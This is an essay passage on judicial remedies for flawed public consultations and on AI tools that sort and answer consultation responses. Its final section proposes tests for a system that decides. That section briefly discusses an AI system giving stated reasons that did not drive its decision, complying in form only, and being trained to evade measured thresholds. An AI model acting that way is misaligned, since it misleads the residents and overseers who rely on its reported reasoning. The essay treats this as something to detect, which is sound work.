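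BUJ's side had also argued that a court could never apply section 31(2A) to an unlawful failure to consult. Dingemans rejected this, and Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley* reports that he relied on *Bradbury*. Everything depended on the facts, and he thought the evidence fell short for three reasons:

- Consultees might have persuaded the executive to keep some courses at Poverest alongside affordable housing.
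- The council had cut its list of surplus properties from twenty to fourteen and then to eleven, so it was not necessarily choosing between the two education centres alone.
- Its plan for the site had already changed from a sale to a housing development, and from fifty homes to forty-four.

According to Solicitors Journal's summary, it was possible, perhaps probable, but not highly likely that the executive would again decide to close the centre. A judge can therefore order consultation even when they think it would probably have changed nothing. Bromley must consult the learners and their carers in line with the Gunning principles before it decides again.

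Burns and Dingemans disagreed about a compromise in which the council would build fewer homes and keep some teaching on the site. Burns ruled it out because it did not meet the council's stated needs. Dingemans thought the executive might have accepted it. Consultation can lead a council to reconsider what it needs, so a judge who treats those needs as fixed assumes that consultation would achieve little.

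### A decision that no court can rerun

A court can't run a substitution test, the obvious way to find out whether one input affects a decision, because it can't change that input, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. Bromley's executive decided once, in January 2025, without hearing from the learners. The same councillors can't make that decision again in the same circumstances with the missing letters in front of them.

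The new consultation won't repeat the conditions of 2025 either. The councillors will know that they lost in court, and the housing plans and the council's finances may have changed. Closing Poverest again won't prove that Burns was right about 2025, and if the councillors keep it open, the publicity may have persuaded them. Similarly, the government again decided to close the Independent Living Fund after losing *Bracking*, but that doesn't show what ministers would have decided the first time with proper advice.

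"Highly likely" is therefore a judgement about a single past event. Judges have no series of similar decisions to count, and no later result can show whether they were right. They treat this uncertainty as a reason for caution, so if they can't tell what would have happened, the claimant normally gets a remedy.

### Unfair but left in place

A court may also leave an unlawful decision standing because undoing it would be disproportionate. The Supreme Court did this in *Moseley* because it thought ordering a fresh consultation would be disproportionate, according to New Law Journal's *Natural justice* (2014). Lord Wilson did not find that a proper consultation would have left Haringey's scheme unchanged.

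Ms Moseley won a declaration that the council had acted unlawfully, but her case came before the 2015 change. Section 31(2A) covers declarations as well as orders that cancel a decision, so a claimant to whom it applies normally gets neither. In BUJ's first case, the judge found that the council should have consulted him but dismissed his claim. The finding remained in the judgment, but the council did not have to act on it.

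### American versions of the question

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts reviewing an agency's action to take due account of "the rule of prejudicial error", so a harmless mistake should not overturn a rule. The Clean Air Act makes such challenges harder, allowing a court to strike down a rule for a procedural error only if there is "a substantial likelihood that the rule would have been significantly changed" without the error.

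Justice Barrett relied on that wording in her dissent in the Supreme Court case *Ohio v. EPA*. The majority had faulted the agency for not explaining whether its pollution plan still made sense with fewer states. Barrett pointed out that the majority had not found the plan itself unreasonable. The agency had since explained that its method for setting each state's obligations did not depend on how many states the plan covered.

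The Clean Air Act wording and section 31(2A) differ most when nobody can tell what would have happened after a proper consultation. An English claimant then normally wins, because the court can't say that the same outcome was highly likely, whereas a rule challenged under the Clean Air Act wording survives, because the court can't say that a significant change was likely. Greenfields, which won because the effect of public comment was unknowable, might have lost under a test like the Clean Air Act's.

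American judges can also send a rule back to the agency without cancelling it (remand without vacatur). The rule stays in force while the agency fixes its reasoning or procedure. In deciding whether to do this, judges consider how serious the fault is and how much disruption cancellation would cause. Leaving the rule in place avoids a gap in regulation, but it weakens the agency's incentive to reconsider. Officials who already have a working rule, and companies that have spent money complying with it, have reasons to want the same rule again.

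### Pointless repetition or a second chance

Supporters of a rule like section 31(2A) argue that quashing a decision harms people who did nothing wrong. In *Bradbury*, another defeat would have meant the planning committee considering two farm roofs for a fourth time, with the same conditions already agreed. After the *BUJ* appeal, Bromley's spokesperson complained that the ruling would probably delay new housing and improvements to a borough-wide service. If a fresh consultation would change nothing, the council would also be asking vulnerable people to plead for a centre that it was going to close anyway.

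That last point supports consulting at the right time more than it supports refusing relief. The argument about cost is better, but it works only if judges can recognise hopeless cases. They can when the error concerns a document they can read. When the error is a failure to ask people for their views, judges have to weigh the case for closure against arguments that nobody has fully made, which brings them close to deciding whether the closure was a good idea. The Court of Appeal has called this "forbidden territory", because Parliament gave such decisions to councils and ministers.

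The section also gives little weight to two purposes of consultation set out in *Moseley*. The outcome for the claimant usually means the decision itself, so under the ordinary test a judge doesn't ask whether people suffered a sense of injustice or lost a democratic say. Those harms could matter only under the exception for reasons of exceptional public interest. In *Coulthard* (2025), a challenge to the ban on XL Bully dogs, the Court of Appeal refused to treat any category of case as automatically within that exception.

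*Coulthard* also shows that a later document can help the government keep a decision it made in breach of its equality duty, even though the courts say officials can't satisfy that duty by justifying a decision afterwards. According to Green and Rowlands, the first judge found that the government's first three equality assessments were inadequate and that it had breached the duty. A fourth assessment was adequate, so she concluded that the outcome would not have been substantially different and refused relief on that ground. The appeal failed.

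Something similar could happen with a sham consultation, because a claimant who proves that nothing would have changed the council's mind seems also to have proved the council's defence. Whether that defence succeeds should depend on what the claimant complains about. If the unlawful conduct is the closed mind itself, the judge has to ask what an open-minded council would have done, and evidence of the real council's determination is irrelevant. The rulings described here don't settle this, because in each of them the fault was a missing step or document, not a proven closed mind.

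A council's determination to stick to its plans can still help it when the complaint is only that it failed to consult. The Bromley judges doubted that closure was highly likely partly because the council had shortened its list of properties and changed its plans for the site. They would have had less reason for doubt if the council had refused to change anything from the start.

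## When AI reads and answers the responses

In *Kohler* and *Stephenson*, the courts examined what human officials had done with the replies to a consultation. Public bodies now sometimes start by using AI to sort the replies into themes, and they could also use it to draft the published response. The four views would treat this differently. A judge who looks only at the timing and the consultation paper doesn't need to know who read the replies. A judge who looks at the decision-maker's mind needs to know which arguments reached the decision-maker, and one who looks at the published response needs to know whether it addresses what people wrote.

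### When a summary is good enough

English and American law both let decision-makers rely on someone else to read the responses, but in England a summary must include any point so important that nobody could properly decide without it. The number of people who make a point doesn't settle whether it is important. In *Kohler*, omitting one respondent's argument was enough to make the decision unlawful. A summary that gives only the general subject of an objection may also be inadequate, as in *Stephenson*. If an important point is missing, the decision is unlawful unless the decision-maker learned of the point in some other way, such as by reading the original letter.

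These rulings concerned summaries by people, so applying them to AI is an inference. The judges asked what reached the decision-maker, and on that reasoning a summary prepared with AI should be treated the same as a civil servant's summary that includes and omits the same points. But AI adds a stage at which an argument can be lost. An official who writes a summary from a chart of themes may never have read the responses, and so may not know about an argument the software missed. A judge might also ask whether a public body may leave the first reading to software. In the first *Morgan* ruling, the court let assistants sift the evidence but assumed that they were people. A later court could extend the permission to software or insist that a person read at least some of the responses.

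### The tools in use

The UK government's main AI tool for reading consultation responses is Consult, built by the Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside government. The team's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that the government runs about 600 public consultations a year and that some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read some responses, draw up a list of themes, and then go through every response and note which themes it contains.

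Consult follows much the same steps. It generates a long list of themes for each question from all the available responses and condenses it, and the policy team then edits the result. A large language model assigns one or more of the final themes to each answer. A dashboard shows how often each theme appears and lets officials read the original text. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool CAT evaluation* describes a separate tool, which the department developed with the Alan Turing Institute for the roughly 55 consultations it runs each year.

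In the United States, at least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) describe several of these tools in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*. The Department of Justice's Docketscope detects duplicate and computer-generated comments, groups comments by topic, and picks out the substantive arguments that the law requires the agency to consider. The Department of Energy's PermitAI extracts points from comments to speed up environmental reviews. Outside researchers can't test Docketscope, so most of the evidence on American practice comes from experiments with general-purpose models.

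### What Consult's scores measure

The Incubator for AI has tested Consult on live consultations by comparing its themes with those of human reviewers. For each answer, an F1 score combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. If the reviewer assigned themes A and C and Consult assigned only A, Consult found half the reviewer's themes and assigned no wrong ones, so it scores 0.67. A perfect match scores 1. The evaluators average the scores over all the answers.

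*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first live test, on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. A government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, gives the scores for the Independent Water Commission's call for views. The largest published test involved 125 reviewers and a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. The department had lost *Clifford* earlier that year.

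| Consultation | Consult against a reviewer | Two reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier test) |
| Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

In the last test, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers, while two reviewers gave the same themes to 65%. The evaluators concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

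The comparison favours Consult, however, because the reviewers saw the themes Consult had chosen and corrected them. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer. One reviewer adds C and another adds D. Each reviewer's list scores 0.8 for agreement with Consult's, but the two reviewers' lists score only 0.67 for agreement with each other. Consult appears more reliable than the reviewers even though both thought it had missed something. Reviewers may also accept a plausible suggestion that they wouldn't have made themselves. A fairer test would have people label the answers without seeing Consult's choices.

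When reviewers corrected Consult in the disability benefits test, they added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times, so they mostly thought it had left something out.

### The point that only one person made

The more serious weakness for a court is that the evaluations concentrate on common themes. Incubator for AI explains that policymakers usually care more about which themes are most common than about exact numbers, so it checked whether Consult and the reviewers ranked the themes in the same order. The rankings nearly matched, differing by half a place per theme on average. But the check left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, so Consult could miss an argument as rare as Kohler's without affecting the result.

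The Scottish test shows how this might happen. Reviewers could label an answer "Other" if it made a point that wasn't on the list. They used the label 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where a reviewer added "Other", the reviewer also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", because they thought the person had given a reason. Some of the "Other" labels were mistakes, or just a way to mark a negative answer. But the reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had been in Consult's first long list and were lost when the list was shortened.

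In the disability benefits test, reviewers marked 4.5% of answers "None of the above". The evaluators reasonably took this as a sign that the list covered every common theme. It also means that about 3,200 of the 70,738 answers in that phase made a point outside the list, and a judge would want to know what those points were.

The choice of model can also determine which arguments officials notice. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 1,260 comments on a US proposal about the food that shops must stock to accept food benefits. On 150 comments that a person had labelled, the models correctly identified whether the commenter supported the proposal about 93–96% of the time. The researchers also asked the models to name each comment's main argument in a word or two. Even after the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings, all four models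 agreed on only 18 comments, or 1.4%. For 78% of comments, they gave three or four different readings.

When the models had to choose from 17 categories written by nutrition experts, they agreed more often, but still on only 30% of comments. Their choices matched the human labels 41% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. Najera and colleagues argue that a fixed list hides disagreement without resolving it.

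In one comment, a convenience store worker objected to keeping a set number of each product on display because fresh food would spoil. One model labelled this "Inventory waste", another "small store burden", and the other two "small business impact". None of these labels is exactly wrong, but an official could identify the problem only from the first. Labels this short inevitably lose detail, so the experiment probably exaggerates how badly a longer summary would do. Its results also apply to particular versions of models that companies often update.

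### Dissent and occupation

A summary may omit some people's arguments more often than others'. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examines Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy, in which the government used language models, with human review, to process more than 64,600 answers. Mahajan scored how closely each response on two topics resembled the nearest sentence in the official six-sentence summary. By his measure, the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% of participants on one topic and 15.3% on the other. The figure was 88% among a group of 193 who distrusted technology and its oversight.

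Mahajan counted people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. About 16% of people fall below that line in any bell-shaped set of scores, so the overall figures are less informative than they seem. The difference between groups is more informative but still uncertain, because the summary on that topic did mention strong scepticism and short replies tended to score lower regardless of content. The study also had no comparable summary written by people alone, so it is unclear whether AI caused the gaps.

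One of Mahajan's examples is closer to a legal problem. The education summary reported that participants had emphasised critical thinking and ethics over narrow technical training. In the responses closest to that sentence, participants wanted the humanities to replace AI-focused training altogether. The comparison came from another language model, so a person needs to check it, but a minister who read only the summary could miss how strongly those participants objected.

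Kim and colleagues tested whether a commenter's identity affects how AI models summarize the comment. They took 182 real comments on environmental rules, removed the details that identified the writers, and added different names and occupations to the same text. Eight models then wrote more than 106,000 summaries. When a comment was attributed to a street vendor instead of a financial analyst, the summary kept less of its meaning and used simpler language. The effect was consistent but small, at about 1% on the measure of meaning and 0.7 of a school grade in reading level. Race had no consistent effect, and gender had none.

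The measure compares the overall meaning of two texts, so it can't show whether a summary dropped a crucial sentence. An agency could avoid the problem by hiding names and occupations from the model, but these details are sometimes part of the argument. In the Medicare consultation on the Alzheimer's treatment, for example, it mattered that the commenters were relatives and carers of people with Down syndrome.

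### A fluent answer that misses the objection

AI can also fail when it drafts the reply. A council's software might answer the objection about the last bus to the other library by saying that the council understands the importance of accessible services and has carefully considered transport links across the borough. This reply is polite and on the right subject, but it doesn't mention the bus.

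American courts reject stock replies, but a language model can make evasion harder to spot by wording the same empty answer differently for every letter. In England, a bad reply wouldn't usually be unlawful in itself, though a claimant could use it as evidence that nobody had considered the objection.

Spangher and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They gave five language models the proposals from 558 US rulemakings, asked how each should change, and compared the models' suggestions with the comments people had sent. The models imitated commenters' style and ways of arguing well, with 65–82% of those features matching a real comment, but only 18–30% of their specific points matched one. The models opposed proposals outright in about 5% of their points, compared with about 30% for people.

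The experiment shows that a model can sound right for a consultation without saying what the people affected would say. Officials who used a model to predict objections, and then read the actual responses less carefully, would probably prepare for the wrong objections. The experiment didn't test whether models can summarise or answer comments, so it can't show how often a drafted reply would miss the point.

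A good AI-written answer raises a different concern, because it may give a sound reason that no official had thought of. That reason can be a genuine basis for the decision if the decision-maker reads the objection and the answer and is persuaded before deciding. If the decision has already been made, the answer is an after-the-fact justification like those lawyers write, produced at much lower cost.

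### Form letters and machine-written comments

A public body doesn't have to read ten thousand identical letters separately. Kim and colleagues found that 6,923 of the 9,438 comments they collected were near-duplicates. Comments written by AI may also add few new arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and language models on 195 newspaper debates, and found that 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique within their debate, versus 3.4% of the models'. Campaigners who gave a model their own facts might get more varied results.

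Officials could miss important points if they discard near-duplicates without checking how they differ. Someone may sign a charity's form letter and add two sentences about their own street. Software that measures overall similarity could treat the letter as a copy, even though those two sentences might be the only ones a court would later call important. Software can also help by removing the shared text and showing officials what each person added.

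### The case for letting AI read

Without AI, busy officials would usually read the responses, and they also miss things, as *Kohler* and *Stephenson* showed. Reviewers often disagreed about which themes an answer contained, even when they started from the same Consult labels. AI can at least process every response before anyone settles the list of themes, whereas officials often draw up the list from a sample. The reviewers in Scotland thought Consult helped reduce their own bias.

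Some findings should also reassure people who don't write like lawyers. Kim and colleagues found that adding spelling and grammar mistakes to weaker comments barely changed the summaries. The Incubator for AI found that Consult was almost equally accurate for people who said they had a disability or health condition and people who said they didn't.

AI can greatly reduce the cost of analysing consultation responses. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a page by Consult's developers, put the annual cost of this work at about £20 million and said early tests suggested the tool would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods. According to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the Water Commission in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Those 22 hours amount to less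 than two seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. A department could use some of the savings to have people read the answers that are hardest for the software to sort.

Najera and colleagues suggest finding those answers by running several models and sending a comment to a person when the models disagree about it. With the experts' list, three or four different readings remained for 156 of the 1,260 comments. One official could read those 156 in a day or two. The method would miss arguments that all the models overlook. A person labelled 40 of the comments, then revised the labels after seeing the models' versions. Nine of the revised labels expressed an idea that none of the models had suggested at first.

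AI also seems to do better with a narrow question than with an open request for themes. Fan and Yao used a model to classify whether a comment addressed a particular obligation in a proposed rule, and its answers agreed closely with those of human readers on a sample of 100 (kappa of 0.82). A council could similarly use a model to search every reply for reasons to delay a closure or for evidence that contradicts the council's own report, and an official would then read the passages it found.

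Some critics would object even if the software never missed an argument. The abstract of the philosophical paper *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, posted by The Living Library, argues that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decision-making, because parts of that process are valuable in themselves as well as for their results. If consultation is partly meant to give people a say, they may feel cheated to learn that no person read what they wrote. But sorting letters is a different task from making the decision, and a resident has more of a say if software gets their argument to the minister than if an official skims their letter and forgets it.

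Using AI could also change what a claimant can prove. If a tool stores every response with its themes, a court could see whether the software picked up an argument and where it was dropped. But departments may be tempted to use the dashboard to argue that the minister could have opened the original response at any time. *Kohler* suggests that this defence would fail unless the minister had opened it or had learned of the point another way.

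## Writing the legal tests as requirements for a trained system

In the examples so far, software sorted the letters or drafted the replies, and people made the decision. Suppose instead that a council gives a trained system its proposal to close a library, along with everything residents wrote about it, and the system returns a decision with reasons. Whether a council could lawfully hand over such a decision is a separate question. The council would need to specify, in terms an engineer could check, that the system must consider the responses and not merely produce documents saying it did.

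A trained system is easier to judge than people are in one respect, because an engineer can copy it, give each copy the same papers, change one sentence in one letter and count how often the decision changes. A court can order Bromley's executive to consult and decide again, but it can't rerun the original decision with the missing letters added.

The legal tests come from the cases, but the measurements proposed below are this report's own. No court has adopted them, and no published work appears to have translated the consultation tests into measurements like these.

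### Law as a guide to AI design

The broader idea of taking requirements for AI from law is older. Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, proposed a "legal informatics approach" to aligning AI with humans. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that the law should require AI agents, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, to obey a broad set of laws by design and to refuse illegal orders. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current systems can read laws in ordinary language. A council could therefore instruct a system to take responses "conscientiously into account", a phrase that no programmer could have coded directly, but it would still have to check whether the system did so.

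*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use law in designing AI systems. Designers can make a system follow the content of legal rules, borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation to guide its decisions, or copy the structure of legal institutions. Applying the consultation tests to a system combines the first and third. The council would hold the system to the Gunning principles as if the system were a human decision-maker, and would borrow the duty to give reasons, which Kolt and colleagues suggest as a model for human oversight of AI. They regard legal compliance as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical behaviour, so a system that passed every test here could still make a bad decision.

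Some of the tests concern a state of mind, which many people doubt a system has. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts can't see into human minds either and have to infer intention from outward facts. For an AI agent, those facts could include its instructions, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and scientific study of its internal workings. They also suggest that lawmakers could define an adapted offence by conduct alone, marked with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human one. The requirements below follow that suggestion and define an open mind by how decisions change when the inputs change, so they apply whether or not the system has a mind.

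### The formative stage

A public body may favour a proposal when it consults, but it must still be able to change the proposal. To test a system for this, the engineer first runs it on the proposal alone and records how often it chooses closure. If it does so in 970 of 1,000 runs (an invented figure), the starting probability is 97%, a strong leaning that the law allows. The engineer then adds a response that should matter a great deal, such as a surveyor's letter showing that the council has overstated the repair bill tenfold, and runs the system again.

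Odds measure the movement better than percentage points do. When the probability of closure falls from 97% to 90%, the odds fall from about 32 to 1 to 9 to 1, the same proportional drop in odds as a fall from 50% to about 22%. An engineer who looked only at percentage points could mistake a strong leaning for a closed mind.

A system could formally comply by starting at 50%, choosing at random until the responses arrived and then choosing closure whatever they contained. A modest starting probability is therefore evidence of genuine compliance only if strong responses also move it in the right direction. The system might also respond only to letters like those the engineer wrote, so the engineer should include the kinds of arguments residents actually make.

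The council should also keep its instructions to the system, because O'Keefe and colleagues think instructions are especially good evidence of what an AI agent intends. An instruction saying that members expect to close the library would be as revealing as the August 2023 email in *Clifford*. Kolt and colleagues want outsiders to have a right to see such instructions. But even if tests show that the system readily changes its answer, they can't show that the decision is still open, because officers may already have signed the demolition contract.

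### Sufficient reasons and adequate time

The duty to give sufficient reasons exists so that people can respond to the considerations that matter. An engineer can find out which considerations matter to a system by removing each item from the papers in turn, such as the repair estimate or the value of the site for housing, and rerunning the decision. If closure falls from 90% of runs to 20% when the housing value is removed, that value largely determines the decision and the consultation paper should have mentioned it. In *Clifford*, where people made the decision, the judge needed internal emails to establish that saving money was a main purpose.

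This works for information in the papers, but a system also uses what it learned in training, which nobody can delete like a page from a file. If the system learned from the council's earlier decisions that small libraries close, residents may not know that their library's size counts against it. The engineer can look for such patterns by altering the proposal, for example by doubling the library's floor area and changing nothing else.

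*Clifford* and *Moseley* both require that the people consulted be able to understand what is at stake, so a council that published every consideration in a 300-page annex could comply in form but still fail the test. The council could test understanding by showing its consultation paper to a sample of residents and asking what they think the decision depends on. The sample should include people who didn't respond to the consultation, because a misleading paper may be the reason they didn't.

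When a system makes the decision, adequate time still means giving residents as long to respond as before, because faster software doesn't help a tenants' association meet sooner. It also means that the system must process every response in full. Models can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so a log showing that the system opened every file would not be enough if it dropped the end of long ones. In an experiment on automatic reviewing described below, the researchers cut long papers to fit, and suspected that one model lost important content because a long set of instructions took up the space. An engineer can test for this by placing a decisive fact at the end of the longest letter and checking whether it has the same effect as it does on the first page.

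### Conscientious consideration: the substitution test

To test for conscientious consideration, the engineer can run the substitution test that a court can't. It needs two sets of trials on arguments taken from the responses:

- In the merit trials, the engineer makes an argument stronger or weaker but keeps its length, its tone and the number of people supporting it.
- In the surface trials, the engineer changes the length, tone or number of supporters but keeps the argument equally good.

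The score is the difference between two rates:

S = (share of merit trials in which the decision changes) − (share of surface trials in which the decision changes)

S can run from −1 to 1. A high score means the quality of arguments affects the decision more than their presentation does. The subtraction is necessary because some systems change their decisions after almost any rewording, and they would appear responsive to the quality of arguments if the engineer counted only the merit trials.

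One example of empty compliance is a system that quotes every letter, answers each one politely and then sides with whichever group sent more. Its published response might impress a reader, but the system would receive a zero or negative score.

### A worked example with invented numbers

One resident writes that the last bus to the other library leaves at 3.10 and school ends at 3.30. For a merit trial, the engineer changes 3.10 to 5.10, which removes the objection without altering the letter's length or tone. The engineer also has to change the bus timetable in the council's papers, or the system would be right to dismiss the new letter as false. For a surface trial, the engineer keeps the bus at 3.10 but rewrites the letter as two angry pages, or adds identical letters from forty neighbours.

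Suppose the engineer prepares 200 trials of each kind and runs them on four systems. All the figures in this table are invented.

| System | Decision changed in merit trials | Decision changed in surface trials | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows merit | 68 of 200 (34%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 0.28 |
| Mostly follows presentation | 24 of 200 (12%) | 58 of 200 (29%) | −0.17 |
| Changes at random | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0 |
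| Never changes | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 |

The last two systems have the same score for opposite reasons, so the council should publish both rates as well as S. S is also less certain when there are fewer trials. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first system's score runs from about 0.21 to 0.35. With 20 trials of each kind and the same rates, it would run from about 0.05 to 0.51, and the council could hardly tell whether merit made much difference.

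The formula also doesn't measure the direction in which decisions move. A system that became more likely to choose closure whenever the case for the library improved would still score highly, so the engineer must record which way each decision moved.

Merit and surface features are not always easy to separate. Forty copies of a letter add no new argument, but they may show that forty families use the bus. An angry tone may indicate how much harm a closure would do. In the surface trials, the engineer therefore has to hold constant the letters' evidence about who is affected and vary only the number of letters.

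### The nearest experiment

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tried something similar on software that reviews scientific papers. They took 133 papers accepted by AI and language-technology conferences and used a language model to make 391 versions with damaged reasoning. For example, a claim that a method beat certain rivals became a claim that it beat all existing models. They made another 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, a few grammatical mistakes or a different layout. Then they compared each automatic review with the review of the original paper by how many comments concerned the soundness of the research, how positive the review was and what score it gave.

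Their summary measure, z, resembles S. It is the average effect of the damaging edits minus that of the harmless ones, divided by the standard deviation of the harmless edits' effects. The division shows whether the difference stands out from the system's ordinary fluctuation, which the confidence interval shows for S.

None of the automatic reviewers responded significantly more to the damaged reasoning than to the harmless changes. The best had a z of 0.126. To check that the method could detect a good reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial one that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score. Its z was 1.702. A council should test its own method with a similar artificial system, because badly made trials might also produce a low S.

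The reviewers also changed their comments a good deal after edits that should not have mattered. Only about 27% to 57% of the points in the two reviews overlapped, depending on the system. The experiment shows that researchers can run a substitution test on long documents, and that a review can be fluent even when it depends little on whether the argument holds. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't establish how current ones would do.

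It also shows that changing only one thing is hard. Human checkers thought that about a fifth of the damaging edits they examined altered more than necessary. They judged that 90% harmed the paper's soundness, but checkers who reviewed the same edits often disagreed about which ones did. Their agreement score was only 0.20, where 1 is complete agreement.

### The duty to answer

American agencies must answer significant comments, but their lawyers can write good answers after the real decision has been made. A stricter requirement for a trained system could be that its stated reasons include the considerations whose removal would change its decision.

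The engineer compares the list of considerations the system named with the list of those that made a difference when removed. Suppose the system names five, removal shows that four mattered, and three appear on both lists. The system has then disclosed three-quarters of what drove the decision, and two of its five stated reasons made no difference. This comparison catches a system that names every possible consideration as well as one that names only the respectable ones. Vague reasons are harder to catch, because a phrase like "financial sustainability and community need" could cover almost anything. The stated reasons must therefore be specific enough for the engineer to know what to remove.

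Removing one consideration at a time can mislead. The repair bill and the fall in visitors might each be enough to justify closure. Removing either one alone would then change nothing, and both would seem irrelevant. The engineer also has to try removing several together. Ten considerations form 1,023 possible sets, counting single ones, so for a large file the engineer will have to test only a sample.

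Asking the system to explain itself is no substitute for these trials. Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and O'Keefe and colleagues would treat that text as evidence, much like a person's written account of their actions. Kolt and colleagues warn that such methods are often unreliable and don't adequately capture the reasons for an output. Human explanations are an imperfect standard too. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a report on a meeting of lawyers and computer scientists in Cambridge, notes that judges often deliberately leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions. A council that required a full account of the system's reasoning would be setting a stricter standard than the law sets for judges.

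The Canadian approach would add a second round, in which the system would publish provisional answers and residents could correct them before it decided. If the system said that a later bus runs and a resident showed that the bus stopped running in June, the engineer could check whether that correction affected the decision. A system that thanked the resident and repeated its answer in new words would be complying in form only.

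### When the decision doesn't move

The system in the last row of the invented table never changed its decision in 400 trials. It may have ignored every letter, or it may have considered them all and correctly found that none was strong enough. The law lets a public body reject everything it hears, provided it considers it first. If the library's roof is about to collapse and the repairs would cost more than the borough's whole library budget, a conscientious councillor would close the building whatever time the bus leaves. S would be zero for that councillor, just as it would be for one who ignored every letter.

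To try to tell whether a system has considered and rejected an argument against closing a library or simply ignored it, the engineer can strengthen the argument and see whether the decision changes. The number of children who depend on the library might rise from ten to a hundred to a thousand, while the repair bill shrinks. If the system still chooses closure when the repairs are free and every child in the borough depends on the library, it isn't considering the argument. If it changes its decision at 600 children, it gives the argument some weight.

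The trials can expose a system whose decision nothing would change, but they can't show how easily the decision should change, or whether 600 is a reasonable number. One councillor might give way at 50 and another, more worried about council tax, at 2,000, and both might have read every letter carefully. Choosing between those numbers is a policy decision, which judges leave to elected councillors.

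S has the same problem. Before any merit trial, somebody has to decide that one version of an argument is better than the other by enough to matter. A high S shows that the system responds to what that person regards as merit. If council officers label the arguments, a system with the same blind spots will score well. Haringey's officials, who misread Reverend Nicolson's letter, might well have labelled his argument irrelevant and then rewarded a system for ignoring it. Residents would be no more neutral if they labelled their own letters.

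An independent panel would do better, especially if it labelled the arguments before anyone ran the system. The council could discard any trial on which the panel disagreed, but that would remove the disputes about values that fill most consultations. The remaining trials would mostly involve factual errors, such as a wrong timetable or a sum that doesn't add up, because people of different politics can agree on those. Even then agreement might be poor, since the checkers in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment were looking for flaws that somebody had planted.

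Language models could do the labelling more cheaply. The Cambridge workshop discussed how closely these models match human judgements of what is reasonable, and Lawfare reports that their outputs imperfectly reflect the views of most populations. Using one would also give the council a second system whose labels somebody had to check.

A narrower test uses the reason a system gives for rejecting an argument. Suppose its stated reason for rejecting the objection about the bus is that the council will pay for a later one. This implies that the objection would count for more without the later bus. The engineer removes the later bus from the papers and runs the system again. If nothing changes, including the probability of closure and the published answer, the later bus was not the real reason. This test needs no outside view of how much a bus matters, because it checks only whether the system's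 output depends on the reason it gave.

This requirement would catch an invented excuse but not a terrible reason applied consistently. A system that openly gave no weight to children's journeys would pass. Somebody would still have to decide whether a public body may reason like that. That question is narrower than how much weight the journeys deserve, and judges already answer similar ones when they ask whether any reasonable authority could have taken a particular view. It also resembles Levin's test for public comments in the United States, under which a court asks whether the agency could reasonably have failed to take account of the point.

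A workable requirement would therefore have three parts. The system must respond to arguments that everyone accepts are decisive, its stated reasons for rejecting the rest must hold up in the trial with the later bus, and a person must check those reasons for any that no reasonable authority could hold. An unchanged decision would prompt these checks but would not in itself count as a failure.

### Fixed rules or standards applied afterwards

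The council must also choose whether to word each requirement as what lawyers call a rule or a standard. A rule sets out in advance what counts as compliance, while a standard names a quality and leaves a judge to decide afterwards whether the conduct had it. "S must be at least 0.2 over 400 trials" is a rule, and "responses must receive conscientious consideration" is a standard. The Gunning principles are standards, which is why four days could be enough for airports and airlines in *Gatwick* when nearly eight weeks was too short for disabled people in *Clifford*.

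Rules suit software in some ways. An engineer can check them easily before the council uses the system, and residents know what to expect. But a threshold of 0.2 would be wrong for the library with the collapsing roof, where a good system's output should hardly change. A threshold also gives the developer a target, and Kolt and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They worry that developers could improve a system's score while training it to commit breaches that are harder to detect.

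A rule that software applies without exception can also be harsher than its drafters intended. Lawfare describes scholars' concern about such "perfect enforcement", which people often resent even when they approve of the law. An automatic minimum of twelve weeks would have given the people in *Clifford* more time, but it would have prevented the urgent consultation on airport slots.

Standards adapt to the facts better than rules do, but they are harder to use in training. A judge can decide next year that this year's consultation was unfair, whereas a trained system learns from scores, so somebody has to turn "conscientious" into a number before the system handles a real consultation response. If people rate its practice answers, the standard becomes an unwritten rule set by whatever those raters reward.

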